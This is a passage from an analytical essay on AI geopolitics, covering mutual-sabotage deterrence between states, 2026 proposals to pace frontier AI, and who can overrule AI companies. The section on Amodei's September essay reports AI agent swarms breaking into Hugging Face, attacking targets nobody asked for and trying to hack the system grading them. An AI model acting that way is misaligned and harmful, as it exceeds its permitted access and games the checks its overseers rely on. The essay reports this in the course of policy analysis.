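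The balance that followed the monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union fell, but came close to disaster. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), President Kennedy put the chance of a catastrophe during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real, and correctly guessed that it was not. Survival is weak evidence that the balance was safe, because even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had about a two-thirds chance of getting through 40 years.

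### How AI differs from the bomb

Unlike atomic bombs, AI already helps to build its successors. Once a country can survive a nuclear first strike and still destroy its attacker, another thousand warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a balance between AI powers might need constant effort to maintain.

AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and an official American report on it, but they still had to build an enormous industry to produce the material for a bomb. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief who already has enough chips can start using it almost at once. The possibility of theft makes an AI monopoly harder to keep and gives a country that is behind an alternative to war.

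In 1946 the American government owned everything it offered to give up. But private companies own the leading AI models, and millions of people use them at work, so no president could simply hand them to an international authority.

Checking compliance would be harder too. Countries were deadlocked for years over nuclear inspections, but satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eventually let them detect tests and monitor much other nuclear activity from outside a country's borders. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because few companies can make them, but knowing where they are reveals only part of what a country can do.

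### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its AI projects.

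The mutual sabotage proposal starts from the fear that a rival could use superintelligence to win total power, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either would threaten the survival of other states, so they will not just wait for it to happen. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the case, presents American readers with a scenario in which Beijing is ahead and on the verge of AI that improves itself. Americans who would want Washington to consider sabotage in that scenario should expect Beijing to consider it when the United States is ahead.

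A state could start by secretly disrupting a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centers. The hope is that each side expects this and so doesn't try to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and his coauthors still want the United States to compete, and they call for keeping advanced chips from spreading, but they distinguish staying competitive from seeking a monopoly.

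A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, whereas MAIM calls for sabotaging a rival's AI before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison makes sabotage look easier than it would be, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test, the United States considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided not to.

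For the threat of sabotage to work, states have to see what their rivals are doing, be able to disrupt it, know roughly what would trigger an attack, and keep any attack from growing into a war. Critics have found problems with all four conditions.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm could matter more and would be much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Kaplan's account of recent progress at Anthropic supports Arnold's point, since it credits most of that progress to better algorithms.

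Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence and attacks. Alternatively, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. Even good spying could make things worse. The information a government needs to judge a rival's progress might also help that government catch up, so the rival would have good reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

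Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on chip tracking and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade reluctant governments to let inspectors in.

In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that using threats to obtain inspections is circular. A state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten to respond, but it would have to make the threat to get the inspections that would reveal this. It could avoid the problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, such as an attack on other industries, but that looks more like blackmail than deterrence. Stalin refused inspectors in 1946, which is not encouraging, although he was in a stronger position than a government whose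 data centers other countries could destroy.

### Being able to stop it

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. Large data centers give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could protect itself better, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on AI.

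Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delays. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly. War games are weak evidence about real sabotage, but they show that it could become routine without stopping either side.

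Missiles would do more damage, but Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would probably need to destroy that many targets to put its rival out of the race, though it might not need to in order to slow a single project.

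Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage does not have to work perfectly. If a government expects attacks on its most dangerous projects, it may choose safer ones, and if it starts fortifying its data centers instead, it reveals its intentions. This seems right for an undecided state, but one that believes AI will decide who rules the world would probably accept a few months' delay.

Theft may be the most practical form of disruption. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very likely steal an American model and so stay competitive, which they offer as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would lead to domination. One reply to their article, defending MAIM, suggests counting theft as a kind of maiming attack because it shrinks the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely than a missile to start a war, but it puts a dangerous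 model in more hands and does nothing to prevent a loss of control.

### Knowing when to act

Hendrycks and his coauthors propose one fairly definite trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of AI research. For instance, thousands of AI systems might design the next generation without human help.

But companies automate research a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney, like Abecassis, compare this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes steps so small that none seems worth a war. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might build its own successor without human help in one or two years. If a company goes from automating half of the work to nearly all of it in small steps, a foreign government will struggle to say which step crossed the line. Abecassis adds that the last stretch might take only days or weeks,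 too little time to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between full automation and superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. For example, the United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where the limit is. This is a good partial answer, but everyone can tell when a cyberattack has blacked out a country, while the two sides could honestly disagree about whether anything has happened in AI research.

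A rough calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. Suppose China regards American domination as half as bad as a nuclear war and sees a 20 percent chance that an American project will soon bring it about. If the harm of nuclear war is set at 1, the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A strike that was certain to stop the project would then be worthwhile if its risk of causing nuclear war were below 10 percent. If the strike had a 50 percent chance of working, that limit would fall to 5 percent. If China became 80 percent sure that domination was coming, the two limits would rise to 40 and 20 percent.

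These numbers are invented, but they show how the threat changes over time. While China is unsure, a strike isn't worth the risk, so the threat of one is not very credible. The threat becomes credible only as the American project gets close to success, when there is least time to negotiate. Washington could make a strike less attractive by protecting its data centers or by convincing Beijing that it has less to fear from an American lead. Lowering China's enmity also makes the race safer in the race model.

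### Keeping an attack from becoming a war

Wildeford and Delaney's main worry is that the victim would retaliate. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a cyberattack would risk nuclear retaliation. China might prefer to risk American domination instead. In that case, MAIM fails because nobody believes the threat. If both sides believe it, Mazarr fears that each will watch the other with growing paranoia, in what he and his RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

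Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning before anything worse happens. They argue that frightened states will consider attacking one another anyway, and that following agreed rules would be less dangerous than improvising. The original proposal also recommends building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

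The two camps disagree on how much to protect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden them too much, because a project that nobody can disrupt would look like a bid for domination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to hide, disperse and defend their data centers so that an attack would be pointless. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making American AI more resilient.

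Mazarr has the better reading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so neither had to fire early. MAIM would deliberately leave each side's most valuable projects exposed to sabotage. But a well-protected AI project, unlike a missile hidden in a submarine, might keep improving until its rivals had no defense. Whether protecting the data centers is safer therefore depends on how suddenly AI could give one country a decisive advantage.

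Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country overtakes the rest, because discoveries will still have to be tested and new weapons manufactured. If he is right, no country will need to attack in a panic. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap, and their advice makes much more sense if that is true.

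Abecassis suggests that states act before research is automated, when there is more to see and more time to respond. They could set limits on chipmaking or on gathering too many chips in one place. These limits would be much easier to monitor, but they would also hold back useful AI.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would keep protecting China and Russia from domination if America gets far ahead in AI, or keep protecting America if it falls behind. Powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that warn of a launch. It might also let a government take over another country gradually through propaganda and surveillance, so that there is never an obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response.

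Even if nuclear weapons still worked, an attacker might doubt that anyone would use them. Amodei wonders whether a democracy would start a nuclear war to stop a drone invasion, which would be worse than a conventional attack but less terrible than a nuclear one. He also notes that countries might disagree about whether AI had made nuclear weapons useless, and that this disagreement could be dangerous.

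He admits that all of this may be impossible. Wildeford and Delaney think countries could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a reliable deterrent without leading in AI, and Amodei wants nuclear-armed democracies to improve theirs. Still, even a small chance of losing its nuclear deterrent gives a democracy a serious reason not to fall far behind in AI.

But it is an equally serious reason for China and Russia to keep America from getting far ahead. An American AI that could find every Russian submarine would frighten Moscow whatever Washington promised to do with it. Russia would also have reason to act early, while its weapons still worked. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country like Russia, with many warheads and a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Building the kind of AI Amodei describes therefore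 becomes more dangerous the stronger his argument is.

### How much military superiority can achieve

A decisive lead might also be worth less than either side expects. In most wars, a country fights for a limited aim and uses only part of its strength. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan and spent about $2.3 trillion there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Even the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of what a technological lead can do, left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

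This should make people skeptical that an AI lead would let democracies reshape other countries. If Chinese leaders were also skeptical, they would have less reason to attack before democracies gained that lead. But the argument may be out of date by then. America gave up in Afghanistan largely because voters and politicians no longer thought the war was worth the lives and money. An army of cheap drones could fight for decades without American casualties, and AI could do much of the policing that occupying soldiers do badly. Afghanistan also shows little about a struggle in which a nuclear power believes its survival is at stake.

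### When pursuing a lead causes the instability

The reply that a balance is unstable depends on AI bringing sudden, decisive advantages. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, several AI powers could coexist fairly safely, and democracies would need to keep up but not to dominate. If one country could suddenly pull away, the argument for seeking a decisive lead would be much stronger, but seeking one would also be much more dangerous, because the countries about to lose would have far more reason to attack.

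Defenders of the entente strategy can answer that MAIM's critics have shown how hard an attack would be. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might gain a decisive advantage simply because China failed to understand what was happening. They also describe a strategy in which Washington hardens its data centers, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements on when to attack and how far to go.

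That strategy might work, but it would require American leaders to bet that China either would not notice the danger or would be too frightened to act on it. It is hard to count on China not noticing, because Amodei has published essays explaining that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, and Chinese analysts can read them. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as evidence that AI companies are planning for the kind of self-improvement that rivals should fear.

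A coalition could reduce the danger by staying ahead without trying to make its lead permanent. It could promise not to automate AI research completely, and let Chinese inspectors verify that it was keeping the promise, if anyone found a way to allow inspections without giving away the technology. But the coalition would then give up much of what could make its lead decisive.

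## The 2026 plan to slow the frontier: is a lead used for caution?

In January 2026, Amodei argued that chip controls would give democracies a buffer, or time to build powerful AI carefully. The argument works only if the leader gives up some of its lead. In September he called on the industry to start slowing down, so it is now possible to compare the argument with what companies and governments did.

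Export controls are the part of the plan that a government can enforce. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in China's catching up. The rest of the plan is voluntary, since no law obliged a leading company to follow it. The company has to slow down even though its closest rivals are usually American, its researchers have to spend the time on safety, and they have to finish that work before China catches up.

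### The September call

At the end of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei borrowed their phrase for his essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By pacing he means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. Two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Amodei's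 account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that an Anthropic researcher had quit days before the essay and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

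Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had something to study. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what its developers intend.

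His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
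3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify compliance.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, and also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". In his reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that pacing was needed, but his only concrete promise was to bring in evaluators. He told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down.

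Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to go public. If every company slows equally, the leader stays in front. Karpf's main question is whether the industry should police itself at all.

The second step makes that question harder. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They are right to be wary, because a few companies with permission to decide together how fast AI improves would have much of the concentrated power that Amodei warns about. But if companies aren't allowed to agree, any company that slows down loses ground to the others. A law setting the same limit for all of them would avoid both problems, and by November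 Amodei was asking for one.

### The November measures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlined what such a law might contain. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test it, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

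The most novel proposal is a speed limit that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much stronger model before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which AI builds its own successors with no human involvement or understanding.

These powers would make it easier to use a lead for caution, but they would belong to a government he considers one of the threats. He asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but in the Pentagon dispute, officials ignored procedures that Congress had already written into law. Parekh recounts that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

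Anthropic took two steps without waiting for a law. It moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Amodei said the training delay would give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had forced the delay. OpenAI had lost time that autumn to forced pauses and a canceled release. A company doesn't need much of a lead to slow down after an accident, so Anthropic's delay is the better test of the buffer argument.

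Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would erase nearly half its lead. But a delay can weaken a company's competitive position and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

### What the delays buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached that conclusion a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The median is taken across a wide range of possible futures in the project's computer model of AI development, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

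The estimated delay is only two or three days because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. That delay is about 6 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that nearly all the progress of those weeks happens anyway. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The 14-day wait does more, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that if a company kept it up while AI automates research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

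*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because it accumulates over successive AI models, but much shorter than the sum of all the waits because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. As an invented example, suppose a company goes through five generations of AI models and loses 25 days of progress each time it goes without the newest one for 60 days. The total delay is 125 days. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right.

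The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out what Anthropic wanted the time for. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing the model, it protects months of lead, regardless of how it affects the date of the next breakthrough. The estimate does show that the delay gives everyone else almost no extra time to prepare.

Other proposals are meant to spread one company's caution to its rivals. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company stop training new frontier models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if no rival also pauses. This plan limits what the company can lose, and its rivals know that the length of the pause depends on what they do.

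OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI developers to agree on a lower limit for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More capable models tend to score lower, and developers would not go below the limit until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game the score.

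Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach focuses on the models that matter, but somebody has to judge whether each one is safe enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to settle disagreements about that. It should be easier to agree on how much computing power a company has used.

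### What governments agreed to

Two and a half weeks after the September essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

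Amodei welcomed the accord as a call for steps like his embedded evaluators. But the commitments in these accounts are about supervision, and none limits how fast a company may improve its models. Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, although Huang had opposed a slowdown less than three weeks earlier.

The agreement with China was also modest. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The governments planned their next exchange for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set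 up a new AI safety channel*, found that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account gave few details.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm like OpenAI's broke into Chinese government systems, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. The talks might also reduce the hostility that makes a race dangerous. But neither government agreed to slow AI development. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

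### Negotiating before the lead runs out

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The November essay contains little about other countries, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

Lifland disagrees because he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is far shorter than that. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. So he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, America would resume only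 if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

Pausing first reverses the order of the Baruch Plan, which put control before disarmament. America would give something up before China had promised anything, which makes a pause a more convincing signal. It might still fail for the reason Baruch's plan did, if China would rather catch up than let inspectors in. An American government would also have to agree to pause, and nothing Trump has said suggests that he would.

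Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. His plan includes talks with China, but he would keep the export controls in place during them, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten control of chips. Chinese leaders may think he is asking them to slow down while also trying to keep them behind.

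Both men's plans depend on a lead, though. America could pause first only because it was ahead, and if the talks failed, it could resume slowly only if it still had some of that lead. Lifland would use the time to seek an agreement, while Amodei would use it mostly for research. If making AI safe takes many years, several months of research can't be enough, so Lifland's is the better use of the time.

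### Whether slowing down helps China

The opposite complaint is that even Amodei's version of a slowdown is too risky for America because China would jump ahead, a danger he had conceded in 2025. His belief that a small lead can widen by itself strengthens the complaint. If the first country to automate AI research may pull away for good, the months just before that point are the riskiest time to slow down, and that is when he wants to do it.

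David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a different objection to the November plan. He called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that a company is trying to write rules that suit itself. New companies might well find testing and audits harder to afford than Anthropic would. But the waiting period is an odd rule for a leader to invent for its own benefit, because it restricts whoever has just built a much stronger model. The question about China remains open whatever Amodei's motives are.

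Parrack (2026) gives the most detailed answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether it would endanger the United States. He concludes that it probably would not, because America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, while its research lead is only a few months.

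He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, so this might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast. It could then slow down to the Chinese company's speed without losing any of its lead. A year's progress would take 1.9 years, which adds nearly the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

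Companies could use computing power not needed for research to run more AI workers, including defenders against cyberattacks. If China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half for research, America could match that with 0.5 of its 9 units and have 8.5 left, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow development much anyway, since accidents had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

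If American companies really do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing quickly, yet Amodei still puts it at no more than 6 to 12 months most of the time. Either the 1.9 estimate is too high or Chinese companies are making up the difference by copying. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count copying as a reason for the US to slow down, since that would slow China too. Parrack warns that the lead is illusory while China can copy or steal American models.

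His argument also depends on the computing power America has now. It would fail if China got around the export controls, so anyone who wants to slow down on these grounds has a strong reason to enforce the controls.

### Whether the lead is long enough

The table gives the lead and the delays in months. The modeled delays refer to different milestones, from automated AI research to superintelligence, so they are only roughly comparable.

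| | Months |
|---|---|
| America's lead over China, in Amodei's November account | Rarely more than 6–12 |
| Lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 | 12–24 |
| Modeled effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay | About 0.1 |
| Modeled effect of a 14-day wait, if a company keeps it up | 0.5–1.2 |
| Modeled effect of a 60- to 90-day wait | 2–5 |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 12–24 |
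| Extra time that Lifland thinks very low risk requires | Many years |

On these estimates, Anthropic's two measures together would delay superintelligence by at most about 40 days. That is less than a quarter of a six-month lead, so it is hard to argue that they would let China win. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a six-month lead if China kept going at full speed, but less than half of a 12-month lead.

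The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be harder to get, because even one year is as long as the biggest lead he usually sees. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't help, because a country that is nine months ahead uses up its whole lead whether it stops for nine months or works at half speed for 18. America could stop for longer only if China slowed down too. If Chinese progress fell to half its normal speed while America stopped, a nine-month lead would last 18 months, which is within Amodei's range. China could slow down because of an agreement, tighter security and chip controls, or because its companies had less to copy. But even then, Lifland's "many years" would require an agreement.

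So the buffer argument gives only limited support to the reply about an unstable balance. A lead does allow some caution, and America's would allow much more than anyone has adopted. But the lead of late 2026 is too short for the caution that Amodei himself thinks necessary. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". This is possible if China also slows down. If only the democracies do, they have to give up some of their lead, and a government that is unwilling to give up any of it cannot use it as a buffer, however far ahead it is.

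Nothing obliges the leading developer to use its lead for caution. Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time, the White House accord is voluntary, and the longer wait was still only a proposal in early December. Amodei's record since September is real evidence that a leading developer may choose caution, but weak evidence about the next one, which may be less worried or have a rival two weeks behind. Defenders who promise that democracies will use a lead carefully therefore need a law that requires their companies to do so, and they need it while those companies are still ahead.

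## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and Anthropic's trust: who can overrule an AI company?

Defenders of the entente strategy also say that a lead held by a group of democracies differs from control by one company. But at the end of 2026, companies hold that lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own the strongest American models, and governments pay to use them. So this defense holds only if someone can overrule an AI company when it matters.

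Single-company control would mean one company had the best AI and could decide alone what to train it to do, who may use it, and what to do with it in private. Directors, investors, employees, rivals and governments might all limit that control. OpenAI's directors tried to in 2023 but failed within a week.

### Why a company is not a state

A company has no army or police. It can't tax, jail or draft people, and few people feel a duty to obey it. Its data centers sit on a country's land and use that country's electricity, so a few dozen police officers with a court order could shut one down in an afternoon. This is roughly why Amodei ranks AI companies below governments as a threat.

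Companies also compete, so a customer who dislikes Anthropic's rules can buy from OpenAI or Google, and an unhappy engineer can work there. Most importantly, governments can pass laws that bind companies, and companies have no equivalent power. When the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026, it showed how much power a state still has over even the richest AI developer.

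This is a strong argument, and history mostly supports it. The alarming exception is the East India Company, which ruled much of India and had around 200,000 soldiers in the early 1800s. Parliament first passed a law to restrain it in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. Many members owned its shares, and it did most of its harm thousands of miles away, where Parliament could barely see what it was doing.

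An AI company's most important work is also hard for outsiders to see. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models, warns that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before it releases anything. Customers can't boycott a model they have never heard of. Competition doesn't help much either, because fear of rivals gives a company a reason to use its best model internally as soon as it can.

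### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit company, limited how much investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft invested about $13 billion on these terms without getting a seat on the board.

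On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no other explanation. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. A deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in which many employees had been about to sell some of their shares, was now in doubt. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman a job running a new AI lab and said it would also hire his colleagues. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, also signed it. By Wednesday Altman was back, and only one of those four directors was still on the board.

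The board had the legal power to fire Altman. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to fire him. But they couldn't make employees stay. The company's value lay largely in the people who knew how to build its models, and Microsoft had the money and computers for them to continue that work elsewhere. The directors had to give in or lose nearly all the staff.

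In the robot-army scenario, people who can refuse orders protect the public, but at OpenAI, employees with that power defeated the board that was supposed to protect the public. Employees will use their freedom to leave against anyone they disagree with, and in 2023 most of them had reasons of both friendship and money to support Altman. Their power may shrink as AI does more of the research. A future board would then have less to fear from a walkout, but so would a chief executive who defied the board, especially one who had secretly made the company's AI loyal to himself.

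These directors handled the dismissal badly, and they might have kept some of the staff if they had published strong evidence, so their defeat doesn't show that every such board must lose. It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of it, while the law firm blamed a breakdown of trust and said product safety was not the cause. Still, a board that wanted to stop a profitable but dangerous model would have the same problem, since employees and investors would lose money at once and the danger might never materialize.

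In a paper that Gioino summarizes, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted, because Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. They see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 not to renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission this kind of power over investors: OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic.

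### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Investors got ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

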